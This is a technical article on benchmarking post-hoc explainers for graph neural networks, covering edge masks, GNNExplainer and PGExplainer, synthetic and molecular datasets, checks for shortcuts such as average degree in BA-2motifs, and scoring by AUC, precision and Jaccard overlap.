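# Benchmarking post-hoc explainers for graph neural networks: measuring explanation accuracy and reporting it with seed-level error bars

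## What a graph explainer outputs and how a benchmark tests it

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by chemical bonds in a molecule or people joined by friendships in a social network. A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input and predicts a label, for instance whether a molecule causes mutations. The network outputs only the label, and an explainer is a method that tries to identify which parts of the graph produced that prediction. Researchers test explainers on artificial graphs whose labels depend on a known pattern and measure how well each explainer finds that pattern.

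### Message passing

Every node starts with a list of numbers called its features, which might encode an atom's element, or be a constant if the nodes have no properties. Each layer of the network updates these lists in three steps, which *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) describes in general form. The layer first computes a message between each pair of connected nodes from their current numbers. For each node, it then aggregates the messages from the neighbours, for example by summing them. Finally, it combines the aggregate with the node's own numbers, using learned weights and a non-linear function, to produce the node's new list of numbers, called its embedding. After one layer, a node's embedding depends on its direct neighbours, and after three layers it depends on everything within three edges.

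In node classification, the network predicts a label for a single node from that node's final embedding. With three layers, an edge four steps away cannot affect the prediction, so an explainer can ignore it. In graph classification, the network predicts one label for the whole graph. It first pools all the node embeddings into one list, for example by taking the largest value in each position, so any edge may matter. The instance, meaning the thing whose prediction needs explaining, is a node in the first task and a graph in the second.

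### The edge mask

The explainers in these benchmarks are post-hoc, meaning they are applied to a trained network, called the target network, without changing its weights. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023) contrasts post-hoc methods with self-interpretable networks, which select a subgraph as part of making the prediction. Self-interpretable networks often have lower prediction accuracy. Post-hoc methods don't reduce the target network's accuracy, but they may pick out features that merely correlate with the task.

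The explainers are also instance-level, meaning they explain one prediction at a time. For each prediction, they output an edge mask, which is a list with one importance score for every edge of the input graph. In *Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, a tutorial for the widely used software library PyTorch Geometric, the user passes in a trained model and a graph and gets back an object with a field for this list.

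Different explainers can score edges on different scales. Some scores lie between 0 and 1, while a gradient can be any positive or negative number or zero, so comparisons usually use the order of the edges. To draw the explanation, a reader can keep only the highest-scoring edges, but someone has to choose how many. Ying and colleagues set the explanation's size to match the correct answer on their synthetic graphs and to 10 on real graphs, where no correct answer was available.

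### Gradient methods

Give every edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ a weight $w_{ij}$, equal to 1 in the original graph, and write $\Phi(G)$ for the target network's output. He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, define the edge gradient as

$$\mathrm{GRAD}(i,j)=\frac{\partial\,\Phi(G)}{\partial w_{ij}}$$

A gradient method scores each edge by the rate at which the network's output changes when the edge becomes slightly weaker or stronger. One backward pass, which training also uses to compute weight updates, gives the scores for all edges at once. The formula contains no random term, so two runs on the same target network and the same graph return the same mask. If the method's benchmark score changes between repetitions, the cause must be the network or the graphs.

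Ying and colleagues argued that gradients suit graphs badly. An edge is either present or absent, and a gradient can be very large over a tiny interval of weights yet be a poor guide to the effect of removing the edge. Kakkad and colleagues add that gradients can saturate, falling close to zero even for edges that matter, where the output hardly responds to small changes in the input. Both objections are sound in principle, but He, Rafiey and colleagues note that earlier comparisons found simple gradient maps to be a consistently strong baseline that often beat more elaborate methods. This is a good reason to include one in any benchmark.

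### The objective behind learned masks

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, the two methods that turn up most often in what follows, search for a mask by optimisation. Both start from the idea that a good explanation is a small subgraph on which the target network still makes its original prediction. There are far too many subgraphs to try them all, so both methods let each edge take a fractional weight between 0 and 1 and adjust the weights step by step. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, give the common form of the objective, which for a single graph $G$ with mask $M$ is

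$$\min_{M}\;\mathrm{CE}\big(f(G),\,f(M\odot G)\big)+\lambda\,\lVert M\rVert$$

Here $f$ is the target network and $M\odot G$ is the graph with its edges multiplied by their mask values. CE is the cross-entropy, which grows as the prediction on the masked graph moves away from the original one. The second term penalizes the sum of the mask values, with weight $\lambda$. Most implementations also add an entropy penalty, which pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1.

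*Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced PGExplainer and the synthetic dataset BA-2motifs. The dataset's graphs have 25 nodes and on average about 51 edges, counting each connection once in each direction. Half of the graphs contain a "house", a square with a triangular roof, which has six connections and so twelve directed edges. With $\lambda=0.005$, the size penalty is about 0.26 for keeping every edge at full weight and 0.06 for keeping only the house. If the network was nearly certain of its prediction on the full graph, the smaller mask has the lower total loss as long as the probability of that class stays above roughly 0.82 on the house alone.

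The prediction may not stay the same, because the target network has usually never seen a fractional edge. Chen and colleagues show a BA-2motifs graph that their network classified correctly until they set the motif edges to 0.9 and the others to 0.3. The prediction then flipped, even though the correct edges had the higher weights. An explainer that follows this objective can be misled if the network behaves oddly on graphs with fractional edges, and this behaviour may vary between trained networks.

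### GNNExplainer: a new mask for each instance

GNNExplainer runs a separate optimization for each prediction and reuses nothing from earlier ones. It gives each edge an adjustable number, converts that number to a value between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, multiplies the edge by this value and runs the target network on the resulting graph. Gradient descent then adjusts the numbers to lower the objective.

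The randomness comes from the starting values. PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.gnn_explainer* draws each one from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2/N}$ for a graph of $N$ nodes, then takes 100 steps by default. With 25 nodes the standard deviation is 0.28, so about two thirds of the edges start with mask values between 0.43 and 0.57.

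The penalties can amplify differences between the random starting numbers. The entropy penalty pushes an edge's score towards whichever end of its range is nearer, and the size penalty pushes it down. With the library's default settings and 51 edges, the two pushes balance at a starting number of about 0.26. If an edge hardly affects the prediction, its score will therefore rise only because its starting number was drawn above 0.26, which happens a little less than one time in five.

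He, Rafiey and colleagues analyse what the optimiser does with edges that do matter. Ignoring the penalties, the best mask value for an edge is 1 if strengthening it raises the output at every weight between 0 and 1, and 0 if strengthening it always lowers the output. In these cases, GNNExplainer follows the sign of the edge gradient. The condition is strong, but they found that it holds surprisingly often. Where it does, many edges' mask values move toward the same value, and the edges' final order depends partly on where those values started and how fast they moved.

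In *GNNX-BENCH*, Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023) ran explainers several times on the same target network with different explainer seeds, the numbers that fix an explainer's random draws. GNNExplainer's selected edges varied the most among the five methods they compared. But the quality of its explanations, measured by whether the selected subgraph preserved the prediction, barely changed. Several different subgraphs can evidently preserve the prediction about equally well.

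### PGExplainer: one scorer for all instances

PGExplainer trains one small neural network to score edges across all instances. For graph classification, this scoring network takes the embeddings that the target network computed for an edge's two end nodes. For node classification, it also takes the embedding of the node being explained, since an edge may matter to one node's label but not to another's. It outputs a single number $\omega_{ij}$ for each edge, which is higher for edges it rates as more important.

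During training, the method samples edge weights around these scores. Luo and colleagues use the formula

$$\varepsilon_{ij}\sim\mathrm{Uniform}(0,1),\qquad \hat e_{ij}=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\log\varepsilon_{ij}-\log(1-\varepsilon_{ij})+\omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

The method draws a new random number $\varepsilon_{ij}$ for each edge every time it samples a graph. The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the edge weights come to 0 or 1. With $\omega_{ij}=1$ and $\tau=2$, a draw of 0.1 gives an edge a weight of 0.35, and a draw of 0.9 gives it 0.83. The target network makes a prediction on the sampled graph, and training adjusts the scorer's weights to lower the shared objective. The paper's *Supplementary Material* reports lowering $\tau$ from 5 to 2 over 30 passes through the data. The scorer's initial weights are also random.

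PGExplainer can stop sampling once training ends. The source code of DGL, another graph-learning library, adds the noise only in training mode and uses $\sigma(\omega_{ij})$ as an edge's weight at explanation time. A trained PGExplainer therefore gives the same mask every time for the same graph. Luo and colleagues also found it faster than GNNExplainer on BA-2motifs, at 80 milliseconds per instance compared with 935, excluding the time needed to train the scorer.

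GNNExplainer starts from a new random initialization for each instance, so the effects of good and bad starts partly cancel in an average over hundreds of graphs. PGExplainer uses one trained scorer for all graphs, so a poor training run can spoil all their masks together, and averaging over more graphs does not remove that effect.

*On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduces SubgraphX, a search method. SubgraphX prunes nodes from the input graph along the branches of a search tree and rates each connected subgraph by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much the subgraph adds to the prediction in combination with other nodes. It estimates that value from random samples of those combinations. Because SubgraphX returns a subgraph, a benchmark that requires a score for every edge has to convert the output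 first.

### One benchmark run

The experiment on BA-2motifs in Luo and colleagues' paper shows the usual sequence.

1. Generate the graphs. Each one begins as a Barabási–Albert graph, a random graph that grows by attaching new nodes preferentially to well-connected ones. Half of the graphs then receive a house and half a five-node cycle, and this small planted subgraph, the motif, determines the label. (The paper's text speaks of 800 graphs, its table of dataset statistics of 1,000.)
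2. Train the target network. Theirs had three message-passing layers, and it trained for 1,000 epochs on 80% of the graphs, with 10% for validation and 10% for testing. It classified every test graph correctly.
3. Explain. Each explainer receives the trained network and the graphs and returns an edge mask for each graph. PGExplainer has to train its scorer before it can do so.
4. Score. The edges inside the motif are the ground-truth explanation, the answer that the dataset's makers declare correct. The usual score is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen motif edge gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other edge.
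5. Average over the instances. This leaves one number per explainer, its explanation accuracy on the dataset, and that number goes into the results table.

Three of these steps involve chance. The graphs are random, the model seed determines the target network's initial weights and the order of its training data, and the explainer seed determines any randomness in the explainer.

The early papers repeated little of this process. Ying and colleagues trained and explained a single network for each dataset. Luo and colleagues ran PGExplainer ten times and reported a mean and standard deviation, but they used one trained network per dataset for all the post-hoc methods and reported the other explainers' scores without any measure of spread. The practice continues in *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026), which uses fixed classifiers as the target networks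 and a single seed setting to control randomness in the explainer experiments.

Chen and colleagues instead trained a new target network for each of ten seeds and applied an explainer to each, because they had noticed that the networks' robustness varied substantially with initialisation. They report a standard deviation of 0.326 for PGExplainer on BA-2motifs, compared with 0.021 in Luo and colleagues' table. Retraining may not explain the whole increase, since the two groups' experiments may differ in other ways. But 0.326 is a very large spread on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and a benchmark with one target network cannot detect variation between networks. If somebody repeated the entire run with a newly trained target network, how much would each explainer's score change, and would the explainers still rank in the same order?

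## Choosing a dataset and checking that the network uses the planted motif

Explanation accuracy is a fair test of an explainer only if the target network's predictions depend on the planted motif. A network can classify every test graph correctly using some other rule, and an explainer that correctly identifies that rule then gets a low score. A benchmark therefore needs a suitable dataset and a few checks on the trained networks before anyone scores an explanation.

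The table lists the datasets that appear most often. Luo and colleagues give the sizes of the older synthetic graphs and Mutagenicity. *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) gives the figures for the next four rows, and *B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) gives those for the last row.

| Dataset | Size | Ground-truth explanation |
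|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | one graph, 700 nodes | five-node house |
| Tree-Cycles | one graph, 871 nodes | six-node cycle |
| Tree-Grid | one graph, 1,231 nodes | 3-by-3 grid |
| BA-2motifs | 1,000 graphs of 25 nodes | house or five-node cycle |
| Mutagenicity | 4,337 molecules | NH₂ and NO₂ groups |
| Benzene | 12,000 molecules | benzene ring |
| Alkane-Carbonyl | 1,125 molecules | unbranched alkane and carbonyl group |
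| Fluoride-Carbonyl | 8,671 molecules | fluoride and carbonyl group |
| SG-Base (from ShapeGGen) | one graph, over 10,000 nodes | houses near the node |
| B-XAIC | 50,000 molecules, 7 tasks | atoms and bonds of the pattern |

### Synthetic graphs

Real graphs rarely come with a known explanation, so researchers built synthetic datasets that do. BA-Shapes is a Barabási–Albert graph of 300 nodes with 80 house-shaped motifs attached to randomly chosen nodes. Random edges are then added as noise, about one for every ten nodes. The network has to assign each node to one of four classes: the top, middle or bottom of a house, or the base graph. For a node in a house, the ground-truth explanation is that house.

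Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid use a balanced binary tree as the base graph and replace the houses with six-node cycles and nine-node grids, respectively. The published descriptions give 80 motifs for both, but the node counts match that number only for Tree-Grid, whose 1,231 nodes are a 511-node tree plus 80 grids. Tree-Cycles has 871 nodes, so the same tree leaves 360 for the motifs, which is enough for only 60 cycles. Anyone comparing new scores with published ones should first count the nodes in their own copy.

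BA-2motifs moves the same idea to graph classification, with one house or cycle attached to each 20-node base graph.

### Molecules

Molecules offer more realistic graphs. The Mutagenicity dataset labels each of its 4,337 molecules by whether it causes mutations in a bacterium. Many papers, including Luo and colleagues', call this dataset MUTAG, but the original MUTAG is a different set of 188 compounds. Agarwal and colleagues use the same name for a subset of Mutagenicity, the 1,768 molecules whose labels match the presence or absence of five toxic chemical groups. This filter removed 59% of the molecules, which suggests that the five groups only loosely account for the labels in the full dataset.

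Researchers also disagree on the right answer for these molecules. Luo and colleagues noticed that carbon rings occur in both mutagenic and harmless molecules, so they counted only the NH₂ and NO₂ groups as the motif and scored only the mutagenic molecules. Agarwal and colleagues counted a carbon ring together with one of these groups as the motif. Highlighting the ring is therefore a mistake in the first benchmark but partly correct in the second.

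Benzene, Fluoride-Carbonyl and Alkane-Carbonyl avoid this problem because a chemical rule defines the label. A molecule is positive in the Benzene task if it contains a benzene ring. In the other two tasks, it must contain both groups in the task's name. *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues, 2020) used versions of these tasks that McCloskey and colleagues had balanced. For two groups P and Q, the data had 1,200 molecules with both, 1,200 with only P, 1,200 with only Q and 1,200 with neither.

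The balance makes it hard for a network to predict the label from only one of the two groups. A network that responds only to fluoride is wrong on every molecule that has fluoride but no carbonyl group, which is a quarter of the data, so its accuracy is at most 75%. If every molecule contained both groups or neither, the same network would score 100%. The copies of Fluoride-Carbonyl and Alkane-Carbonyl in the table have different sizes, so it is worth recounting the four combinations before relying on the balance.

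### ShapeGGen and B-XAIC

Agarwal and colleagues wrote ShapeGGen, the dataset generator in their GraphXAI library, to avoid known weaknesses of the older synthetic sets. It generates many small subgraphs, each around one motif, and links them into a single large graph. A node's label depends on how many motifs touch its direct neighbourhood. In the standard version, SG-Base, that number is always one or two. If two house-shaped motifs touch that neighbourhood, removing either changes the correct label, so neither is redundant. Users can also change the motif, the share of informative node features and how similar connected nodes are.

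The ground truth may still differ from what the network uses, for two reasons. A node's label depends on the number of motifs within one step of it, but for a three-layer network the ground truth marks all motif nodes within three steps. Also, 4 of the 11 node features in SG-Base correlate with the label, so a network could learn part of the task from them without using the house motifs. Agarwal and colleagues say that ShapeGGen's explanations are not prone to the known pitfalls, but the generator can't control what a trained network uses.

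Proszewska and colleagues built B-XAIC because they considered the synthetic graphs too simple and the existing molecular sets too small and limited in their tasks. It uses 50,000 molecules from ChEMBL, a public database of drug-like compounds, and has seven tasks of increasing difficulty. The easiest three are detecting boron, phosphorus or any halogen atom. The other four are detecting indole (a two-ring structure), PAINS (a list of patterns known for causing false alarms in laboratory screens), more than four rings, and a ring of more than six atoms.

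B-XAIC also covers graphs that have no correct atoms to highlight. If the task is to detect boron and a molecule contains none, no atom matters more than the others. AUC cannot be computed for such a molecule because there are no motif atoms to compare with the rest. B-XAIC instead checks whether the explainer's scores contain outliers, and treats a mask without outliers as correct.

### How an accurate network can bypass the motif

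Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer argued in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021) that the older datasets don't allow a fair comparison of explainers. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises their objections, several of which concern what the network has learned.

A network may predict one class by default. On BA-2motifs, for example, the constant term in its last layer could favour "cycle", so that the network predicts "house" only when it detects evidence of a house. In a graph with a cycle, the cycle's edges then contribute nothing to the prediction, and an explainer can't be expected to select them. An average over both classes can hide this, so a benchmark should report explanation accuracy for each class separately.

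Evidence can also be redundant. If a molecule has two benzene rings, either one is enough to make it positive, and a network may rely on just one. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) points out that comparing an explanation with only one of several valid answers can make it look worse than it is.

The same thing can happen inside a single motif. Suppose that a network recognises the house by its triangular roof, which has three of the six edges. An ideal explainer gives those three edges the highest scores and ranks all the other edges in the graph at random. A roof edge beats every edge outside the house, while each of the other three house edges beats an outside edge half of the time. The AUC is

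$$\frac{3\times 1+3\times 0.5}{6}=0.75$$

An explainer that highlighted the entire house would score 1.0, although half of its explanation is irrelevant to this network.

Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, looked for such cases on BA-Shapes. They trained a three-layer network, gave it different parts of the graph around a node, and measured the entropy of its prediction, which is lower when the network is more certain. For the middle nodes of a house, the average entropy was 0.96 with the house alone and 0.93 with the whole neighbourhood the network can use. They report no spread for these averages, so the small difference means little. More importantly, the square or the triangle alone usually led to the correct prediction too, with similarly low entropy, so the full house was sufficient but wasn't the smallest sufficient explanation.

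They propose a motif search as the remedy. For each class and each trained network, the benchmark tries several candidate subgraphs and uses the one with the best accuracy and entropy as the ground truth. This ties the ground truth to the network, as it should, but it may favour GNNExplainer and PGExplainer over gradient methods, because those two also search for small subgraphs that preserve the prediction. The search also has to be rerun whenever the network is retrained.

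Simple methods can also recover the planted answer without examining the network. In BA-Shapes the node being explained sits inside its own house, so the edges closest to it are mostly correct. Personalized PageRank scores nodes by how often a random walk visits them if it keeps restarting from the chosen node. It doesn't use the network's weights, yet *GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022) found that it performed best on synthetic benchmarks. The networks may still have used the houses, but a high score on these graphs is weak evidence that an explainer's output reflects anything about the network.

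Finally, if the network often predicts the wrong label, its predictions probably don't follow the intended rule, so failing to find that rule shouldn't count against an explainer.

Faber and colleagues built three datasets to avoid these problems. Their code repeats the experiment ten times by default. In the infection dataset, a node's class is its distance from the nearest infected node, and the explanation is the path between them. He, Rafiey and colleagues reused this dataset but kept only nodes with a single shortest path, because two equally short paths would bring back the redundancy. They also left out nodes five or more steps from any infected node, which have no ground-truth explanation. Another of Faber and colleagues' datasets includes negative evidence, meaning parts of the graph that count against the prediction. GNNExplainer kept only the positive evidence there, while edge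 gradients recovered both kinds, a difference that an ordinary motif benchmark would not have revealed.

### Average degree in BA-2motifs

Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda, in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks* (2024), give the clearest example of perfect accuracy without the motif. They trained three kinds of network on BA-2motifs and three similar datasets, and all of them reached an accuracy of 1 on the training, validation and test graphs. They found that the average degree (the average number of edges attached to a node) is enough on its own to separate the classes in three of the four datasets.

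For BA-2motifs the arithmetic is short. A house is a five-node cycle with one extra edge across it. The degrees that Fontanesi and colleagues report fit a 20-node base with 19 edges, one edge joining the motif to the base, and 5 or 6 edges in the motif. That makes 25 edges for a graph with a cycle and 26 for a graph with a house. With $E$ edges and $N$ nodes, the average degree is

$$\bar d=\frac{2E}{N},\qquad \bar d_{\text{cycle}}=\frac{50}{25}=2,\qquad \bar d_{\text{house}}=\frac{52}{25}=2.08$$

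Every graph in a class has the same mean degree $\bar d$, which a graph neural network can easily compute. If all nodes start with the feature 1, a single layer that sums over neighbours gives each node its degree, and averaging over the nodes gives $\bar d$. Any threshold between 2 and 2.08 then classifies every graph correctly, so the network never has to distinguish the motif from the rest of the graph.

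The same shortcut works on BA2grid, where one class contains a grid and the other has no motif. Average degrees range from 1.87 to 1.93 in one class and from 2.20 to 2.40 in the other. It also works on GridHouse, where the label depends on whether a graph contains both a grid and a house or only one of them, and average degrees range from 2.06 to 2.30 in one class and from 2.34 to 2.50 in the other. It fails on HouseColors, where the label depends on the colour of the house and average degrees range from 2.03 to 2.35 in both classes.

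Fontanesi and colleagues then defined a second ground truth for the degree rule. It marks the nodes with more than three neighbours, since these raise the average the most. In BA-2motifs, nearly all of them are in the base graph. The two middle nodes of a house have three neighbours inside it and the other three have two, so a house node can have more than three neighbours only if it is a middle node that is also linked to the base graph.

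They scored the same explanations against both ground truths, computing the AUC over nodes instead of edges. The table shows the results on BA-2motifs for two explainers. Class activation mapping (CAM) works on networks whose output is a weighted sum of node contributions, and uses those contributions as the scores. Integrated Gradients (IG) adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

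| Network | CAM, motif | CAM, degree rule | IG, motif | IG, degree rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GESN | 0.769 | 1.0 | 0.776 | 1.0 |
| GIN | 0.911 | 0.812 | 1.0 | 0.412 |
| GC | 0.843 | 0.965 | 0.893 | 0.958 |

The graph echo state network (GESN) repeatedly applies the same message-passing step with fixed random weights. CAM looks like a mediocre explainer for this network when scored against the motif, at 0.769, but it scores a perfect 1.0 against the degree rule.

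The 0.769 is roughly what a ranking by degree would produce. In a tree grown by preferential attachment, about two thirds of the nodes have only one neighbour, whereas every motif node has at least two, so ranking by degree places the motif above most of the base graph. A rough calculation from the expected degrees gives this ranking a motif score a little under 0.8, without any information about houses or cycles.

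Each layer of GIN, the graph isomorphism network, passes sums over neighbours through a small neural network. IG's score on GIN shows the opposite pattern, falling from 1.0 against the motif to 0.412 against the degree rule. An explainer that ranks all five motif nodes first and orders the rest at random should score about 0.39 on the degree rule. IG's score is close to that, so here it seems to have found the motif and little else.

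The third network, GC, uses another kind of graph convolution. Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that GIN and GC prefer the motif and GESN prefers the degree rule. The BA-2motifs results don't support this well for GC, because both explainers match the degree rule better than the motif. An explanation can score high on both. If it ranks two well-connected base nodes first and the five motif nodes next, its degree score is 1.0 and its motif score is 0.9. GC may use a mixture of the motif and the degree rule.

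It is also circular to use explainers to find out what a network has learned and then use that network to judge explainers. On BA2grid, CAM's explanations of GIN match the motif (0.954) better than the degree rule (0.822), while IG's explanations of the same network match the degree rule (1.0) better than the motif (0.863). Fontanesi and colleagues suspect that gradients favour well-connected nodes when the node features carry no information. If so, a high score on the degree rule can come from the explainer rather than the network. They also report only one selected network per architecture, so we can't tell from the table whether GIN would learn the same rule with another model seed.

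HouseColors helps to show whether a low score comes from the explainer or the network. It has no degree shortcut, and CAM and IG score at least 0.947 on all three networks, so the networks probably use the colored houses. GNNExplainer scores only 0.517 on GIN, about the same as random scores. The network is unlikely to be the cause, because CAM and IG recovered the right nodes from it.

### Checks to run before scoring

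The network should classify test graphs accurately, and clearly better than a constant answer would. B-XAIC shows why this comparison matters. It rates networks by F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. GIN's F1 for detecting large rings is 92.98, but only 5.54% of the molecules have a large ring. If the F1 is an average over both classes weighted by their size, always answering "no" gives about 91.8. ProtGNN, a self-interpretable network, scores 91.63 with each of three different backbones, which looks very much like a constant answer. GIN has learned little more than the class sizes here, so masks for this task are a poor basis for ranking explainers.

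A network needs high accuracy, but even excellent accuracy doesn't prove that it uses the planted motif. Proszewska and colleagues take GIN's near-perfect performance as a sign that it relies on the right chemistry, but concede that they can't guarantee this. The GESN result shows that this inference does not hold in general. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues saw a related effect during training, where explanation accuracy declined in later epochs independently of how well the network generalised. Benchmark designers can also discard poorly trained networks, but they need to set the rule for doing so in advance.

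The next step is to look for shortcuts in the data with one-feature classifiers. Each classifier uses a single threshold on one simple quantity, such as a graph's number of nodes, number of edges, average degree or count of a given node type. It is fitted on the training graphs and tested on the test graphs. On BA-2motifs, the edge count alone classifies every graph correctly.

Node classification needs the same test with features of single nodes. The published edge count for BA-Shapes implies that a base node has about ten neighbours on average, while a node in a house has fewer than three. Degree should therefore identify most house nodes, though it can't separate the top of a house from the bottom. This matters especially for the GraphXAI version, which has only two classes, inside a house and outside.

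A successful one-feature classifier proves that a shortcut exists, but it doesn't prove that the network uses it. Sometimes the feature is also the intended answer, as in B-XAIC's phosphorus task, where the presence of a phosphorus atom perfectly predicts the label by design.

**A random explainer** shows what score an explainer can get with no information. Its AUC should be close to 0.5, and Fontanesi and colleagues measured values between 0.495 and 0.512. For other metrics, the random score isn't obvious in advance. On SG-Base, Agarwal and colleagues measured the overlap between the selected nodes and the correct ones. Random node scores got 0.148, which was higher than Integrated Gradients (0.142), PGMExplainer (0.133) and GNNExplainer (0.102). Without the random baseline, a reader might have thought those three explainers were weak but useful.

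Two further controls take little extra work. Scoring a method that uses only the graph, such as personalized PageRank or distance from the explained node, shows how much of the score comes from the motif's position. Running the explainer on an untrained network shows how much comes from the explainer's bias toward certain structures. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues ran this second control and, as hoped, found only random-level accuracy on average. If an explainer scores well above chance on untrained networks, its score on trained ones should be compared with a baseline other than chance.

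**Intervening on the motif.** The most informative check is to edit the graph and see whether the prediction changes, because this needs no explainer. After the edit, the motif and the shortcut have to imply different classes. On BA-2motifs, deleting the edge between the two middle nodes of a house turns it into a five-node cycle, but it also lowers the average degree from 2.08 to 2. A network that uses the motif and one that uses average degree would both predict "cycle" for the new graph, so this edit can't distinguish them.

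A better edit starts from a graph with a cycle and adds one edge between two base nodes. The motif is still a cycle, but the average degree is now 2.08. A network that relies on the motif should still predict "cycle", and one that relies on the average degree should switch to "house". The added edge creates a loop in the base graph, which the network hasn't seen in training, so the edge's two ends should be far enough apart not to form a triangle or another five-node cycle. As a control, one can move an edge within the base graph without changing the number of edges. Neither rule predicts a switch here, so frequent switches would mean the network is sensitive to something else.

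Giving the network only the motif is easier, but the result is harder to interpret. Himmelhuber and colleagues reduced GNNExplainer's explanations for top nodes in BA-Shapes to six edges, and the network's prediction changed for 66% of the nodes. The explanations may have missed important edges, or the network may behave unpredictably on such small graphs. Editing one or two edges keeps the graph much closer to the training data.

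Choosing test molecules is often easier than editing them, since arbitrary edits can produce chemically impossible molecules. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues took this approach in an experiment where they planted the shortcut themselves. Half of their training molecules had neither group P nor group Q, and the other half all had P, which alone determined the label. In successive training sets, they increased the share of P molecules that also had Q. They tested the networks separately on molecules with P but not Q and on molecules with both.

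As Q became more common in training, the networks got worse at recognising P alone and better at recognising P and Q together. The explanations shifted in the same way. When CAM explained a graph convolutional network, its explanations agreed more with the combined pattern as the network relied on that pattern more. Scoring the explainer against P alone, the official labelling rule, would have lowered its score for correctly following the network. A test set with the same mixture of molecules as the training set would not have revealed the change in the network.

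If a network fails these checks, it is better to change the data and retrain the network. For BA-2motifs, the generator could vary the number of base edges so that the average degrees of the two classes overlap, as they do in HouseColors. The one-feature test then shows whether the shortcut is gone. That test needs to run only once per dataset, but the interventions should be repeated for every trained network, because a network trained with a new seed may learn a different rule with the same perfect accuracy.

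## Scoring an explanation against the known motif

Once the checks suggest that a network uses the motif, the benchmark can compare each explainer's edge mask with the motif's edges. Common scores are AUC, precision at k and Jaccard overlap. Explainers can rank differently under different scores, and each score depends on details such as which edges to count.

### Three scores on one graph

In an invented example, a graph has ten edges, six of them in the motif. An explainer gives the motif edges scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, and the other four edges 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1.

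AUC compares every motif edge with every other edge. With $M$ for the motif edges, $O$ for the others and $s_e$ for the score of edge $e$,

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{|M|\,|O|}\sum_{e\in M}\sum_{f\in O}\Big(\mathbf 1[s_e>s_f]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[s_e=s_f]\Big)$$

There are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs here. The four highest motif edges each score higher than all four non-motif edges, which gives 16 pairs. The motif edges at 0.4 and 0.3 each score higher than only the non-motif edges at 0.2 and 0.1, which adds 4. The AUC is 20/24, or 0.83.

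The other two scores need a list. Let $T_k$ be the $k$ highest-scoring edges. Then

$$\text{precision at }k=\frac{|T_k\cap M|}{k},\qquad \text{Jaccard}=\frac{|T_k\cap M|}{|T_k\cup M|}$$

With $k=6$, the list contains the edges scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Four of them are in the motif, so precision is 4/6, or 0.67. The list and the motif together cover eight edges, so the Jaccard overlap is 4/8, or 0.50.

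AUC depends on the whole ranking, while precision and Jaccard depend only on which edges are on the list. The table shows the original ranking and three variations. Each ranking runs from the highest-scoring edge to the lowest, with M for a motif edge and o for any other edge.

| Ranking | AUC | Precision at 6 | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| M M M M o o M M o o (original) | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| M M M M o o o o M M | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
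| M M M M M o o o o M | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| M M M M o o M M, then 42 o | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

When $k$ equals the size of the motif, Jaccard is $p/(2-p)$, where $p$ is precision, so the two scores rank explanations of a single graph identically. Their averages over several graphs can still rank explainers differently. Suppose one explainer finds four of six motif edges in each of two graphs, and another finds all six in one graph and only one in the other. The first has the higher mean precision (0.67 against 0.58), but the second has the higher mean Jaccard (0.55 against 0.50) because Jaccard favours an explainer that is sometimes completely right.

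The chance level for AUC is 0.5 whatever the size of the motif, but for precision and Jaccard it varies. Picking six of the ten edges at random gives an average precision of 0.60 and an average Jaccard of 0.44, so a precision of 0.67 and a Jaccard of 0.50 are hardly better than chance on this graph. If the graph had 50 edges, random precision would be 0.12, and 0.67 would be a strong result.

All three approaches are in current use. AUC over edges is the main accuracy measure in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026), while *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) defines accuracy as Jaccard overlap, which it calls intersection over union. The word "accuracy" is ambiguous on its own, since Himmelhuber and colleagues found papers that used it for the AUC, for the matching rate between selected and correct edges, and for the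 proportion of explanations that are correct.

### Why a high AUC can hide a poor list

Most graphs have many more edges outside the motif than inside it, and an explainer can easily rank most of the outside edges low. Each low-ranked outside edge raises the AUC, as in the last row of the table, but a reader who looks at the six highest-ranked edges sees no improvement.

Himmelhuber and colleagues measured this effect for GNNExplainer. For nodes at the top of a house in BA-Shapes, the average AUC was 0.98, but a list of six edges contained only 65% of the house. They recommend the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over lists of different lengths and is not raised by edges that stay at the bottom. This area was 0.69 for the top nodes. For the middle nodes of a house, the AUC was also 0.98, but the precision-recall area was 0.51 and the six-edge list contained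 51% of the house. For cycle nodes, the AUC was only 0.71, yet the precision-recall area was 0.55 and the six-edge list contained 52% of the cycle. Much of the AUC difference between houses and cycles probably comes from the number of easy edges around a house.

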